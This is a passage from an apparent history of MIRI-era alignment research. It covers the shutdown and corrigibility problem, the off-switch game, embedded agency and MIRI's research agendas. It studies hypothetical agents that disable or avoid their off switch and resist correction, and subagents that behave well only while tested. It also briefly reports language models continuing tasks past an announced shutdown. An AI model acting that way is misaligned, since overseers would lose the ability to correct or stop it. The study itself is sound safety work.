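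*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference would be good enough. Among other conditions, the person must remain vigilant and able to shut down the agent and all its helpers, whatever the agent does first, and the agent must lose nothing by being careful. These conditions assume away much of what made the problem hard.

A better formula would still have left two questions open. An agent should put some effort into keeping itself easy to shut down, but nobody knew how much. If it put this above everything else, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that its button worked. It is also hard to say what shutting down means for an agent in the middle of a task. A dam controller that simply stopped during a flood could let the town flood, but one that first had to make everything safe might stay active for days. Soares and colleagues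 concluded that the problem was "wide open" and that its solution might not use utility functions at all.

### A robot that does not know what you want

Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, thought an agent that was uncertain about its objective might accept correction without any added mechanism. In the group's "assistance game", a robot tries to maximise a person's utility function without knowing what it is, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. This approach is close to the meta-utility function that Steinhardt had recommended to Yudkowsky in 2013.

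*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose a household robot is considering repainting the kitchen. It believes there is a 60% chance that its owner would like this, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0.

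If it paints without asking, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it waits and she always chooses what is best for her, it paints only when she would like it, so it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. Being switched off saves this robot from making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational owner, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad for her.

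If the owner makes mistakes, whether the robot does better by waiting depends on how unsure it is. If she chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 points, still more than the 2 for painting immediately. But if the robot were 99% sure that she would like the new colour, painting immediately would be worth 9.8 points and waiting only 8.9, so it would paint without asking. Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

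Designers can't make a robot as unsure as possible about what its owner wants, because it would then be unable to choose useful plans. "The Off-Switch Game" found that extra uncertainty hurt the robot's performance more when it had more options. The paper also pointed out that being correctable is useful even for a robot that knows its owner's values exactly, because she may know a fact that it doesn't. The argument of Soares and colleagues for correctability does not need this reason.

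*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. In this version, a rational robot never defers to a person who knows less than it does, even though it wants only what the person wants. A person watching a more capable machine would often know less than the machine does.

### Fully updated deference

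Soares and colleagues had rejected uncertainty as a solution in their 2015 paper. They imagined programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people, and the mistake is in the goal of maximising satisfaction.

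MIRI's researchers later named the more general version of this objection "fully updated deference". An AI that is unsure of its goal defers to people because they know something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee that moment, it has a reason to avoid being shut down in the meantime.

For example, the painting robot expects 5 points if it waits for its error-prone owner. If it could disable its switch, read her messages until it knew for certain what she wanted, and then decide, it would expect 6 points. It would therefore disable the switch. The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, a limit they acknowledged in their conclusion.

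If the robot's rule for learning its goal is correct, the owner gets the kitchen she wants and the disabled switch does little harm. But if the rule is wrong, and the robot learns from her messages what the neighbour wants, she can no longer correct it. The AI's uncertainty about its goal therefore gives people control only until it has learned enough, whether or not it has learned the right thing.

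Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when its programmer tries to switch it off, it concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it had to guess between the other two now, it would be right half the time, so it might do better to let people take over if they would achieve more than half of what it values. But it can do better still by resisting, finding out which of the two is right, and filling the universe with that. All three of its theories are false, and it has no way to discover this.

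Russell replied in the same post that an AI should never be in this position, because it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its programmers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. If they left out the true goal but included one that was 0.1% different, he thought people would probably still end up far better off than they would by their own efforts. He also rejected the charge that learning values only moves the problem up a level, arguing that writing a program to find square roots is a different and much easier problem than working out the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head.

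On shutdown, Russell argued that continuing to observe is an action like any other, so the AI would check with people before doing it unless it was sure they would agree, for example because observing was harmless.

Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values could be far simpler than the values themselves. But he expected that any rule people then knew how to state would settle on something so far from what people value that pursuing it would destroy everything they care about. An AI can stop learning while still uncertain if it expects that further evidence isn't worth the resources needed to collect it. He added that even a perfect rule would solve a different problem, because the resulting AI would do the right thing by itself but still not let people shut it down.

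Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the main disagreement was whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that no evidence would correct. Russell's figure of 0.1% makes this look unlikely to matter because he measured the error by how much people would lose, which programmers can't measure in advance. A small mistake in the rule might do people very little harm, or it might leave out something they could not do without. Yudkowsky worried about the second case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

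### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), written with MIRI's support, examined a simple programming mistake in an assistance game, known technically as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A robot can do a safe job worth 1 point or a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. The person knows what the risky job is worth and tells the robot what to do. In 10% of robots, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot's program values the bad version of the risky job at 54 points.

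A faulty robot always takes the risky job, because it thinks the job is worth at least 2 points whatever the person says. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the job is bad, which loses her 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points on average. Even if everything else goes perfectly, she can expect at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6 points, so she would be better off without the robot.

Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help if the robot treats the order only as evidence about her wishes, because no such evidence makes shutting down look better to a faulty robot. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the order, she can tell it to do the safe job and shut it down if it starts the risky one. That earns 1 point from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9.

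Carey then let the robot avoid the situation in which the shutdown order works. A faulty robot does so because it expects to lose a lot by being shut down. Armstrong's compensation keeps the robot from avoiding the button only if avoiding it would leave the robot worse off. If the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, perhaps by using its parts for something else, it will.

Carey recommended a small shutdown module whose code people could check rigorously and which would work even if the programmers had made large mistakes everywhere else. The rest of the AI should have no reason to remove the module and a small reason to keep it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework, but did not do so.

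The off-switch theorem still holds, since Carey's examples violate its assumption that the robot's beliefs about the person are correct. But he was right that this is an odd assumption for a safety device, because people mostly need a shutdown button when something in the design has already gone wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a continuing debate over whether the robot's disobedience is desirable or a defect. It is desirable when the robot understands the person's interests better than her orders express them, but an observer may be unable to tell that robot from Carey's faulty one.

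### Christiano's broader idea

Paul Christiano, one of the four participants in MIRI's first workshop, used the word "corrigibility" more broadly. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he wanted AIs that would keep helping people find out whether they had built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed, make better decisions and remain in control of their resources.

Christiano proposed an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference for being able to correct it. When she presses the off button, it turns off because that is what she wants at that moment. It needs no compensating term and doesn't have to learn anything from the press. He also thought the agent would need only a rough understanding of people to predict that an overseer who presses "off" wants the machine off, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her.

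In an assistance game, the robot accepts correction because this helps it achieve what the person values in the long run. If it gets those values slightly wrong, the robot and the person become adversaries. Christiano agreed with MIRI on this point, and said that such mistakes were inevitable.

Christiano's most influential claim was that corrigibility is a "broad basin of attraction". An agent usually wants its successors to share its own preferences, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share its overseer's preferences, because even if it doesn't yet understand her perfectly, it knows she would rather have a more faithful assistant. Its mistakes would therefore tend to shrink with each generation. Fallenstein had expected the values of an AI that made a billion small changes to itself to drift, but Christiano expected a corrigible AI to keep noticing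 and correcting the drift. He compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano found corrigible behaviour easy to predict only because he was human. He also worried that a principle an AI had learned while weak might have extreme results when the AI reconsidered it after becoming more intelligent. Christiano answered that it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a misleading plan. He did not expect the AI to reconsider corrigibility as a principle, because it would be part of how the AI reasoned. But he conceded that an AI could learn corrigibility badly, and that learned corrigibility would not protect people against that failure.

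In Christiano's account, an agent's goal need not be exact, provided the agent is already close enough to corrigible and its training has carried over to new situations. He thought people would get a great deal of evidence about this long before AIs became dangerous. MIRI's researchers doubted that evidence from weak systems would apply to strong ones, a doubt Yudkowsky had expressed to Steinhardt in 2013. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that no result has settled the question.

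### Thornley's theorem and agents without a preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley returned to the formal problem in a 2024 paper for decision theorists. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes one of the paper's theorems. In it, an agent can leave its button alone, make it less likely that anyone will press it, or press it itself. Most of Thornley's six assumptions are standard conditions of consistency. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He also assumed that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not care about interfering with the button, apart from its effects.

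Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects with a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the press. The dam controller with scores of 10 and 2 is one example, but the theorem doesn't require a utility function, so it covers a much wider class of agents.

This suggests building an agent that has no preference either way. Armstrong's method tried to do this by making the two scores exactly equal, but then any small change makes the agent prefer one option. Thornley instead proposed incomplete preferences, which people often have. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and a career in music usually still can't choose if the law firm adds $100 to the salary, so they didn't value the two options equally. Thornley's agent has preferences only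 between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If it is going to run for two hours, it would rather do well than badly in that time, but it has no preference between running for two hours and running for five. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it doesn't have to be unsure of its goal.

In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to change the game's length. According to Thorstad, the agents learned to choose almost at random between the available game lengths, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

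Thorstad objected that neutrality about length wastes much of what an agent could do. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and gets 100, while a neutral agent gets 50.5 on average. That loss is real, but the shutdown problem is about agents that extend their own running time whenever that would be useful. People could still choose to give a neutral agent more time. The objection would be more serious if neutral agents also neglected long projects that people had asked them to finish.

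Thorstad mainly criticized the use of the theorem as a reason to expect catastrophe. When he tells his dog to drop something disgusting, the dog drops it, although it would have preferred to eat it if he had said nothing. Similarly, he argued, an urgent request to shut down gives an AI evidence that carrying on would be very bad, and an AI that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. He accepted that it is hard to build an AI that always does what people want. But he thought an AI could fall well short of that without being so unconcerned with people that it would cause a catastrophe after they had emphatically told it to stop.

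This is Russell's side of the earlier dispute, and Carey's sign error is an answer to it. Thorstad's reply works for an AI whose goal gives real weight to what people want and which reads their requests correctly. MIRI wanted corrigibility for cases where one of those conditions had failed. Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show how common such cases would be, and tests on language models don't settle that question either. In some tests, a few leading models carried on with a task past an announced shutdown. Clearer instructions mostly stopped this, but the tasks were harmless, such as solving maths problems.

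### Other designs since 2024

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed giving an AI the final goal of being shut down and making people's approval of its work the way to achieve that goal. If the AI escaped their control and could reach its own off switch, it would shut itself down. This deliberately abandons the third requirement of Soares and colleagues, who had worried that such an AI would do something harmful to provoke people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this danger is less serious than it seems.

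*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts an arbitrary goal into one that accepts updates. Its design meets the first three requirements and the fifth, and an extension deals with the fourth, which utility indifference fails. Unlike the off-switch game, it does not need an AI that already wants what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Russell's approach with Thornley's in an assistance game where the person can also send a shutdown instruction.

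Researchers have made progress on the toy problem since 2015, when no proposal met all five requirements. The newer designs still begin with a goal that someone can write down and an agent that pursues it. Developers of today's AI systems train a neural network and then have to find out what goals it has, so a proof about a goal doesn't tell them whether their system has that goal.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

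Max Harms, a MIRI researcher working independently on this question, thought the field had been wrong to treat corrigibility as a limit on some other goal. In *CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) recommended training an AI with corrigibility as its only final goal. If an AI also wants to make the world better, it has a reason to resist any correction it thinks would make the world worse, and that reason may outweigh its corrigibility. If it wants only to be corrigible, it still does useful work because its makers want the work done.

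Harms argued that corrigibility is nearly the only useful goal that an AI would not try to protect from change. An AI that has almost the right values will resist being given the right ones, but an AI that is almost corrigible should help its makers fix what is missing. He agreed with Christiano about this advantage, but he did not expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences, and thought developers would have to aim for it. He also thought existing training methods might achieve it in familiar situations, since corrigibility is a much simpler idea than human values.

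Harms tried to define corrigibility mathematically, and in November 2025 he reported that the definition had failed badly. It measured people's power as the difference between the outcome if the AI responded to their real values and the outcome in a comparison case. An AI could increase the difference by making the comparison case terrible, and the comparison case was the one that would actually happen. An AI that maximised his measure would therefore have ruined the world. Neither Harms nor the researchers who read his work had noticed this for more than a year.

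He also became more doubtful about the basin, because repairing a small shortfall in corrigibility might take a large change in the AI's design, which could move it out of the basin. He feared that without a better theory of what to look for, developers would remove the visible signs of trouble long before they fixed the underlying problem. These concerns brought him closer to MIRI's original argument for doing theory first, though he still considered corrigibility the best target.

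Nobody has properly tested the idea. Potham and Harms (2025) suggested in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* how to test it with language models, for example by training them on written principles that cover only corrigibility and then attacking them to find where they resist correction. Harms said in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no experiments had followed from his proposal.

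### Oversight before ethics

Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei co-founded, chose the kind of mixture that Harms warned against. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful, honest and caring about the world. But in the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over being broadly ethical during the current period of AI development.

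Anthropic gives the same reason that Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. Its training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that neither the company nor the model has noticed, and if so, people need to be able to correct the model. The company says it does not value obedience above goodness, and that a good person in Claude's position would accept oversight too. It asks Claude not to actively undermine people with the proper authority to check AI systems, for example when they tell it to stop what it is doing, but it does not ask for "blind obedience", even to Anthropic.

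Anthropic asks mainly that Claude not get in the way of oversight, which is a weaker demand than the 2015 definition makes. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would preferably help its programmers and would repair a broken shutdown button. The priority Anthropic gives to accepting oversight matters most if Claude ever becomes convinced that a good person would resist. Claude's good values would then no longer give it a reason to accept oversight, and people would have to rely on training having instilled that priority anyway.

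A commenter on LessWrong's page about *Claude's new constitution* reported that some people preferred what they saw as OpenAI's approach of making models follow orders. They feared that a model with long-term goals of its own might decide to undermine its overseers for the greater good, even if its makers had told it not to. A model that only follows its current instructions has no such goals to weigh against them.

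A model that only follows instructions will also follow bad ones. Harms accepted this risk, writing that a corrigible AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse, so a superintelligent one would be safe only if it answered to wise people. Anthropic reduces the risk by giving its models values that can lead them to refuse, but then it has to rely on those values never outweighing the instruction to accept correction.

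## What did MIRI mean by deconfusion?

Deconfusion was Nate Soares's term for making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". By late 2018 MIRI had a theory of uncertainty about mathematics that was far too slow to run, and a decision theory that depended on a diagram nobody knew how to draw. In an update that November, Soares wrote that the purpose of these theories was deconfusion, and that they were not intended for AI engineers to use. Engineers were using neither theory at the time.

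His first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 equal to 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor defined two collections as the same size if you can pair off their members. If you add eight new items to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, you can pair the new items with 1 to 8 and each old number with the number eight higher, so 8 plus infinity is still infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no single answer, because removing infinitely many whole numbers can leave eight, none, or infinitely many.

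At twenty, Soares was not as good a mathematician as Cantor, but the puzzle no longer troubled him because he had learned Cantor's concepts. Once one person has done the hard thinking, others can learn the result.

He also described how Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in three lines of mathematics, which other physicists could then build on.

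Soares thought discussion of AI risk had already changed in the same way. In 1998 serious people said things like "we could just unplug it", and conversations made little progress. Twenty years later a 14-year-old could avoid such conversations by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He believed machine-learning researchers began to take the risk seriously only once the people warning about it had coherent arguments, because good scientists can "smell nonsense".

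These examples show that clarifying concepts can be extremely valuable, but Soares picked them knowing how they had turned out. Faraday also had experiments that worked whether or not he could explain them, and physicists could check Maxwell's equations against measurements. MIRI, by contrast, had proofs about idealised agents and very little to measure.

### Why aiming an AI might need clearer concepts

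Soares's argument for doing this work before anyone builds a smarter-than-human AI has four steps:

1. Such an AI would be extremely good at searching for ways to bring about a result. The more powerful the search, the more precisely people have to aim it.
2. Precise aiming requires precise concepts. Soares suspected that "optimization" and "aiming" were not precise enough, since he had to be careful not to talk nonsense when he explained them himself.
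3. People can build a powerful AI by trial and error without having these concepts.
4. They may therefore have such an AI before they can say exactly what aligning it would mean.

Soares supported the third step with the example of evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone understanding the process. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the resulting brains pursue things that were merely correlated with doing so, and people now play video games and use birth control. Today's developers train AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. He feared that this could also produce a system that scores well while pursuing something else.

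He gave an example of a question he could not yet state properly. Nobody worries that the chess program Deep Blue or the Go program AlphaGo will take over the world, partly because they reason only about a board. Some dangers seem to begin when an AI reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It cannot mean that the AI considers an exactly correct description of reality, because ancient people reasoned well without knowing any physics. Perhaps it means having a small model of the whole world, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't.

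The second step is the most doubtful. People bred tame dogs from wolves without a theory of tameness, by keeping the animals that behaved well. But wolves cannot see through their breeders' plans, and MIRI expected that a superintelligent AI would. The argument for precise concepts therefore depends on the older claim that good behaviour in tests may not last once an AI becomes much more capable.

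### The rocket analogy

Soares had been explaining the idea with rockets for three years before he used the word "deconfusion". In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), he imagined a world that has invented flight but not calculus or the physics of orbits, and wants to land people on the Moon. Safety engineers would stop the rocket from exploding, and others would choose a landing site. Somebody would also have to work out how to get to the Moon, because pointing the rocket at it and steering along the way doesn't work.

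Researchers on this last problem might begin by asking how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air. (The answer is horizontally, at about 7.9 kilometres per second.) They know, as a rocket engineer might point out, that nobody will fire rockets out of cannons. But if they cannot solve even the cannonball problem, they don't understand motion in space well enough to plan a landing.

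Yudkowsky expanded the analogy into a dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), which Soares recommended to his readers. In the dialogue, a cannonball that keeps returning to where it started stands for the tiling agents problem, and the lack of calculus stands for uncertainty about mathematics. Soares had explained in the 2015 essay that he wanted calculus so that people could discuss curved paths at all, not so that pilots could add up small corrections faster. Similarly, the existing theories of rational agents could not describe any agent that people could build. He was not picturing an AI that fails because it handles uncertainty about mathematics badly.

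A commenter on the essay compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers working on the safety of the Saturn V Moon rocket using what they knew about fire arrows. Another replied that MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians of that time studying calculus and gravity, which would have been difficult but much more feasible.

The analogy clearly explains what MIRI was trying to do, but it is weak evidence that MIRI was right. Readers already know that calculus exists and that a Moon landing needs something like it. Nobody knows whether alignment has an equivalent, and Soares acknowledged that without hindsight, researchers might spend their time on a dead end. Engineers can also learn from rockets that miss, so the analogy doesn't explain why theory has to come before testing. For that, MIRI relied on its separate argument that the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI could be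 catastrophic.

### Embedded agency

At about the same time, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant restated MIRI's research problems in *Embedded Agency*, which contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees through a screen, acts on through a controller, and can hold entirely in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same materials, and can alter herself. Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant wanted one for agents like Emmy, and they divided that problem into four areas.

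The first is decision theory. Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would earn it more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

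1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The program does get $5, and because it never takes the $10, anything follows from the false statement that it does.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and arithmetic can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove P itself. The program finds that proof and takes the $5.

People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant concluded that people make this choice in a way that nobody yet knows how to write down as a rule.

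The second area, embedded world-models, is about how an agent can represent a larger world that contains it. Suppose you are mapping a road that is still being built, and the builders will read your map and deliberately build a different route. You cannot draw an accurate map, because the map affects the road. An agent's beliefs can affect its world in the same way if others can read or predict them.

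Robust delegation is about handing work to a more intelligent agent, which might be a successor or the agent's own later self. This is also hard for the successor, which Demski and Garrabrant compared to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and the adult can make it seem to want almost anything by asking questions in the right way.

The fourth area, subsystem alignment, is about an agent whose parts work against it. An agent that builds houses might create a helper that cares only about stairs, and the helper would want stairs even where they didn't improve the house. This can also happen by accident. An agent that solves a problem by searching through a huge number of programs may select one that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while the agent is testing it.

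Demski and Garrabrant used a simple case to show why testing may not catch such a program. Suppose a program must never print a 0, nobody can understand its code, and so far it has printed only 1s. The longest time a program of a given length can run before printing its first 0 grows faster with that length than any function a computer can calculate, so no practical amount of testing is enough in the worst case. The problem would be easy if people could read the code. The example illustrates Amodei's remark in 2013 that transparency was the linchpin of the debate.

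Most of MIRI's earlier problems fit into the new areas:

| Area | What the agent has to do | Earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Choose, when its choice is itself a fact about the world | Logical counterfactuals, copies and predictors |
| Embedded world-models | Represent a world larger than itself | Uncertainty about mathematics, naturalized induction, ontology identification |
| Robust delegation | Trust a smarter agent with its goals | The Löbian obstacle, corrigibility, learning values |
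| Subsystem alignment | Keep its parts from working against it | None of the six topics of 2014 |

The regrouping dropped the 2014 agenda's division into reliability, correction and good goals. Under robust delegation, a programmer who wants a correctable AI and an AI that wants a trustworthy successor face versions of the same problem. MIRI added subsystem alignment as a category in its plans for 2018, after three of its researchers spent part of 2017 on misaligned subagents that might arise inside ideal predictors such as Solomonoff's.

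### Was deconfusion the aim from the start?

In the 2014 agenda, by contrast, Soares and Fallenstein said the work would give engineers something they would eventually use, as chess programmers used Shannon's game tree. They wrote that even a theory too idealised to use directly would provide the conceptual tools "needed to design and evaluate safe heuristic approaches".

The agenda also linked some problems to particular dangers. Soares and Fallenstein warned that systems built on unsatisfactory methods of imagining other actions could systematically behave in undesirable ways, even if they were otherwise aligned. They wrote that if a system became superintelligent by modifying itself, its effect on the world would depend entirely on whether it had reasoned correctly about the modifications. A reader could fairly conclude that MIRI expected an AI to fail because of a bad decision theory.

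In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant rejected that reading. They worried that developers would build powerful agents while using the wrong basic concepts. They did not have in mind real systems causing harm because they are "bad at counterfactuals", and they certainly did not expect anyone to write an AI in formal logic. They described their work as closer to science than to engineering, because it started from whatever puzzled them rather than from a system's requirements. They called the four areas largely a "refactoring" of the 2014 problems, a programmer's word for reorganising code without changing what it does.

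There is good evidence that the general idea is older than the word "deconfusion". In 2013 Yudkowsky already treated the Löbian obstacle mainly as a starting point for thought. In the 2015 essay, Soares described the goal of alignment research as "shared language and tools" for devising and judging ways to make powerful AI act as intended. He later apologised for his academic papers because he thought they had poorly explained what he used to be confused about.

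By 2018, MIRI had changed its account of how soon the work would be useful and how anyone could tell. Soares's benchmark in 2015 was the diamond-making program, and he said that anyone who could write it would have done a large share of the research. In 2018 he still hoped for an eventual theory that AI researchers could use, but he judged each result by whether it made researchers less confused. Logical induction met that standard because it gave a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. The new standard was easier to meet, but meeting it showed less about how far MIRI still had to go.

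### An agenda for machine learning

MIRI also tried to work more directly on the kind of AI that companies were building. In July 2016, it announced a second agenda in *New paper* (2016) and said it would spend about half its time on it. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it gave the name "agent foundations" that month to its 2014 agenda, until then its only research programme, partly to tell the two apart.

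*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out the new agenda. It starts from systems that learn from data, and covers how to give them better objectives and limit the damage if those objectives are wrong. Its eight topics include training a system to help people judge its work, limiting its side effects, and getting it to imitate people safely.

One topic was getting a system to notice when its training examples don't settle how to classify a new case. Taylor and colleagues illustrated it with an old story about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network was suspiciously accurate because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it had learned to detect brightness. They wanted a system that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy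 day and ask for help.

Another topic was mild optimisation, or getting a system to stop when it has done well enough. Taylor had already proposed a rule for this called quantilization, which Demski and Garrabrant later discussed. People supply a range of actions that they trust on average. The system then picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of these, because the single highest-scoring action may score highest only through a scoring error. Suppose the scores are wrong by at most 0.01 points on average. Even if all the error is in the top 1%, the system will overestimate its choice by at most 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 point on average.

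Demski and Garrabrant noted that an agent following this rule has no particular reason to build successors that follow it, so the safeguard might disappear when the agent improves itself. This weakness raises MIRI's older questions again.

MIRI did not keep to its plan to spend half its time on this agenda. It reported in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on the machine-learning problems during 2017. It still considered them highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other work. Its annual progress ratings out of 5 are consistent with this. For 2016, it had predicted a 3 for both error tolerance and value specification, the categories that covered most of this agenda, but gave itself a 1 and a 2. It gave its work on uncertainty about mathematics and naturalized induction a 5 that year.

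### New directions from 2017

MIRI reduced this work just as it came to expect general AI sooner. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Rob Bensinger gave several reasons for the new forecast, including AlphaGo, which went from losing to weak professionals to dominating the strongest ones within a few months, without any major conceptual advance. He added that if general AI came soon, it would probably have more in common with existing machine learning.

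Soares still doubted the 2016 agenda because he thought that a general AI built on principles similar to those of today's systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made great progress on making such systems robust. MIRI therefore began to look for something to replace those principles. It started hiring software engineers, and the first recruits joined by December 2017. Its winter fundraiser brought in about $2.5 million from 358 donors.

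Soares described the new work only in outline. Its ideas came from him, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun an earlier version about three years before. The most ambitious goal was a new basis for optimisation that would be as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. The researchers also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could build in a fully understandable form, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested on a computer. Soares warned that their methods would not be classifying pictures of cats "anytime soon". The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language closely linked to mathematical logic.

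A commenter on LessWrong questioned whether this was possible even in principle. The commenter argued that any model that can recognise cats has to be very complicated, so changing the method of optimisation would not make it simple. At most, one could hope to arrange the complexity in pieces small enough for people to understand.

### Keeping the results private

In 2017 MIRI decided to keep its exploratory work private until at least the end of that year. In November 2018 it extended this policy to most of its research, which would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release it. Soares gave several reasons.

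He thought the ideas were not yet useful to anyone else, just as most scientists could ignore Faraday's notebooks and wait for Maxwell. Writing up the ideas and defending them to people who did not share MIRI's concerns would take time from research he considered urgent.

MIRI also feared that clearer concepts would help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer reports that the square root of 2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42 instead of giving a single rounded figure. This makes errors visible but does not speed anything up, so publishing an idea like that is harmless. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of idea one has found.

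The fear also affected the research. Soares reported that he and his colleagues tended to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone agreed not to share anything.

He listed five drawbacks of the policy. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, to speed up other people's work, to get outside feedback, and to persuade donors, who would see less of the work they were funding. Secrecy would also create social problems and extra administration. He expected the drawbacks to be substantial, although he was not very worried about slowing down other researchers. MIRI planned to use workshops and internships to make up for some of the damage to recruitment.

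Bensinger (2018) shared the update on LessWrong as *On MIRI's new research directions*, and some readers there defended the policy. One thought it very bad for building a research field but sensible for a group that wanted only to make progress. Another recognised the drawbacks of self-censorship from their own work on preventing biological attacks. A doctoral student working on related problems was frustrated that they might duplicate results MIRI already had. Another commenter pointed out that people who might not join the field for years were learning it from MIRI's published work.

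The policy's most serious harm to this kind of research is the loss of outside criticism. Soares admitted that people would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through "abstract arguments", with only weak support from practical demonstrations. Researchers can feel less confused and still be wrong. Logical induction did not have this problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues published their definition and proofs, and anyone could check whether the algorithm had the properties they described. Soares himself had said that scientists could detect incoherent ideas, but the policy kept MIRI's work from most of the scientists who could have checked it.

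He could reply that the ideas would face this test once they were ready, but until then outsiders could not tell slow success from failure. MIRI's annual progress ratings did not help, because Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 left out any research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon. MIRI scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it re-evaluated its strategy.

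## Did MIRI believe that specifying human values was the easier part?

By 2023 anyone could ask a language model whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a sensible answer. Some people thought this counted against MIRI, whose researchers had written at length about how hard it would be to tell a machine what people want. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the main difficulty had always been something else. The argument that followed was about both AI and what MIRI had meant between 2013 and 2017.

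### What MIRI wrote about values

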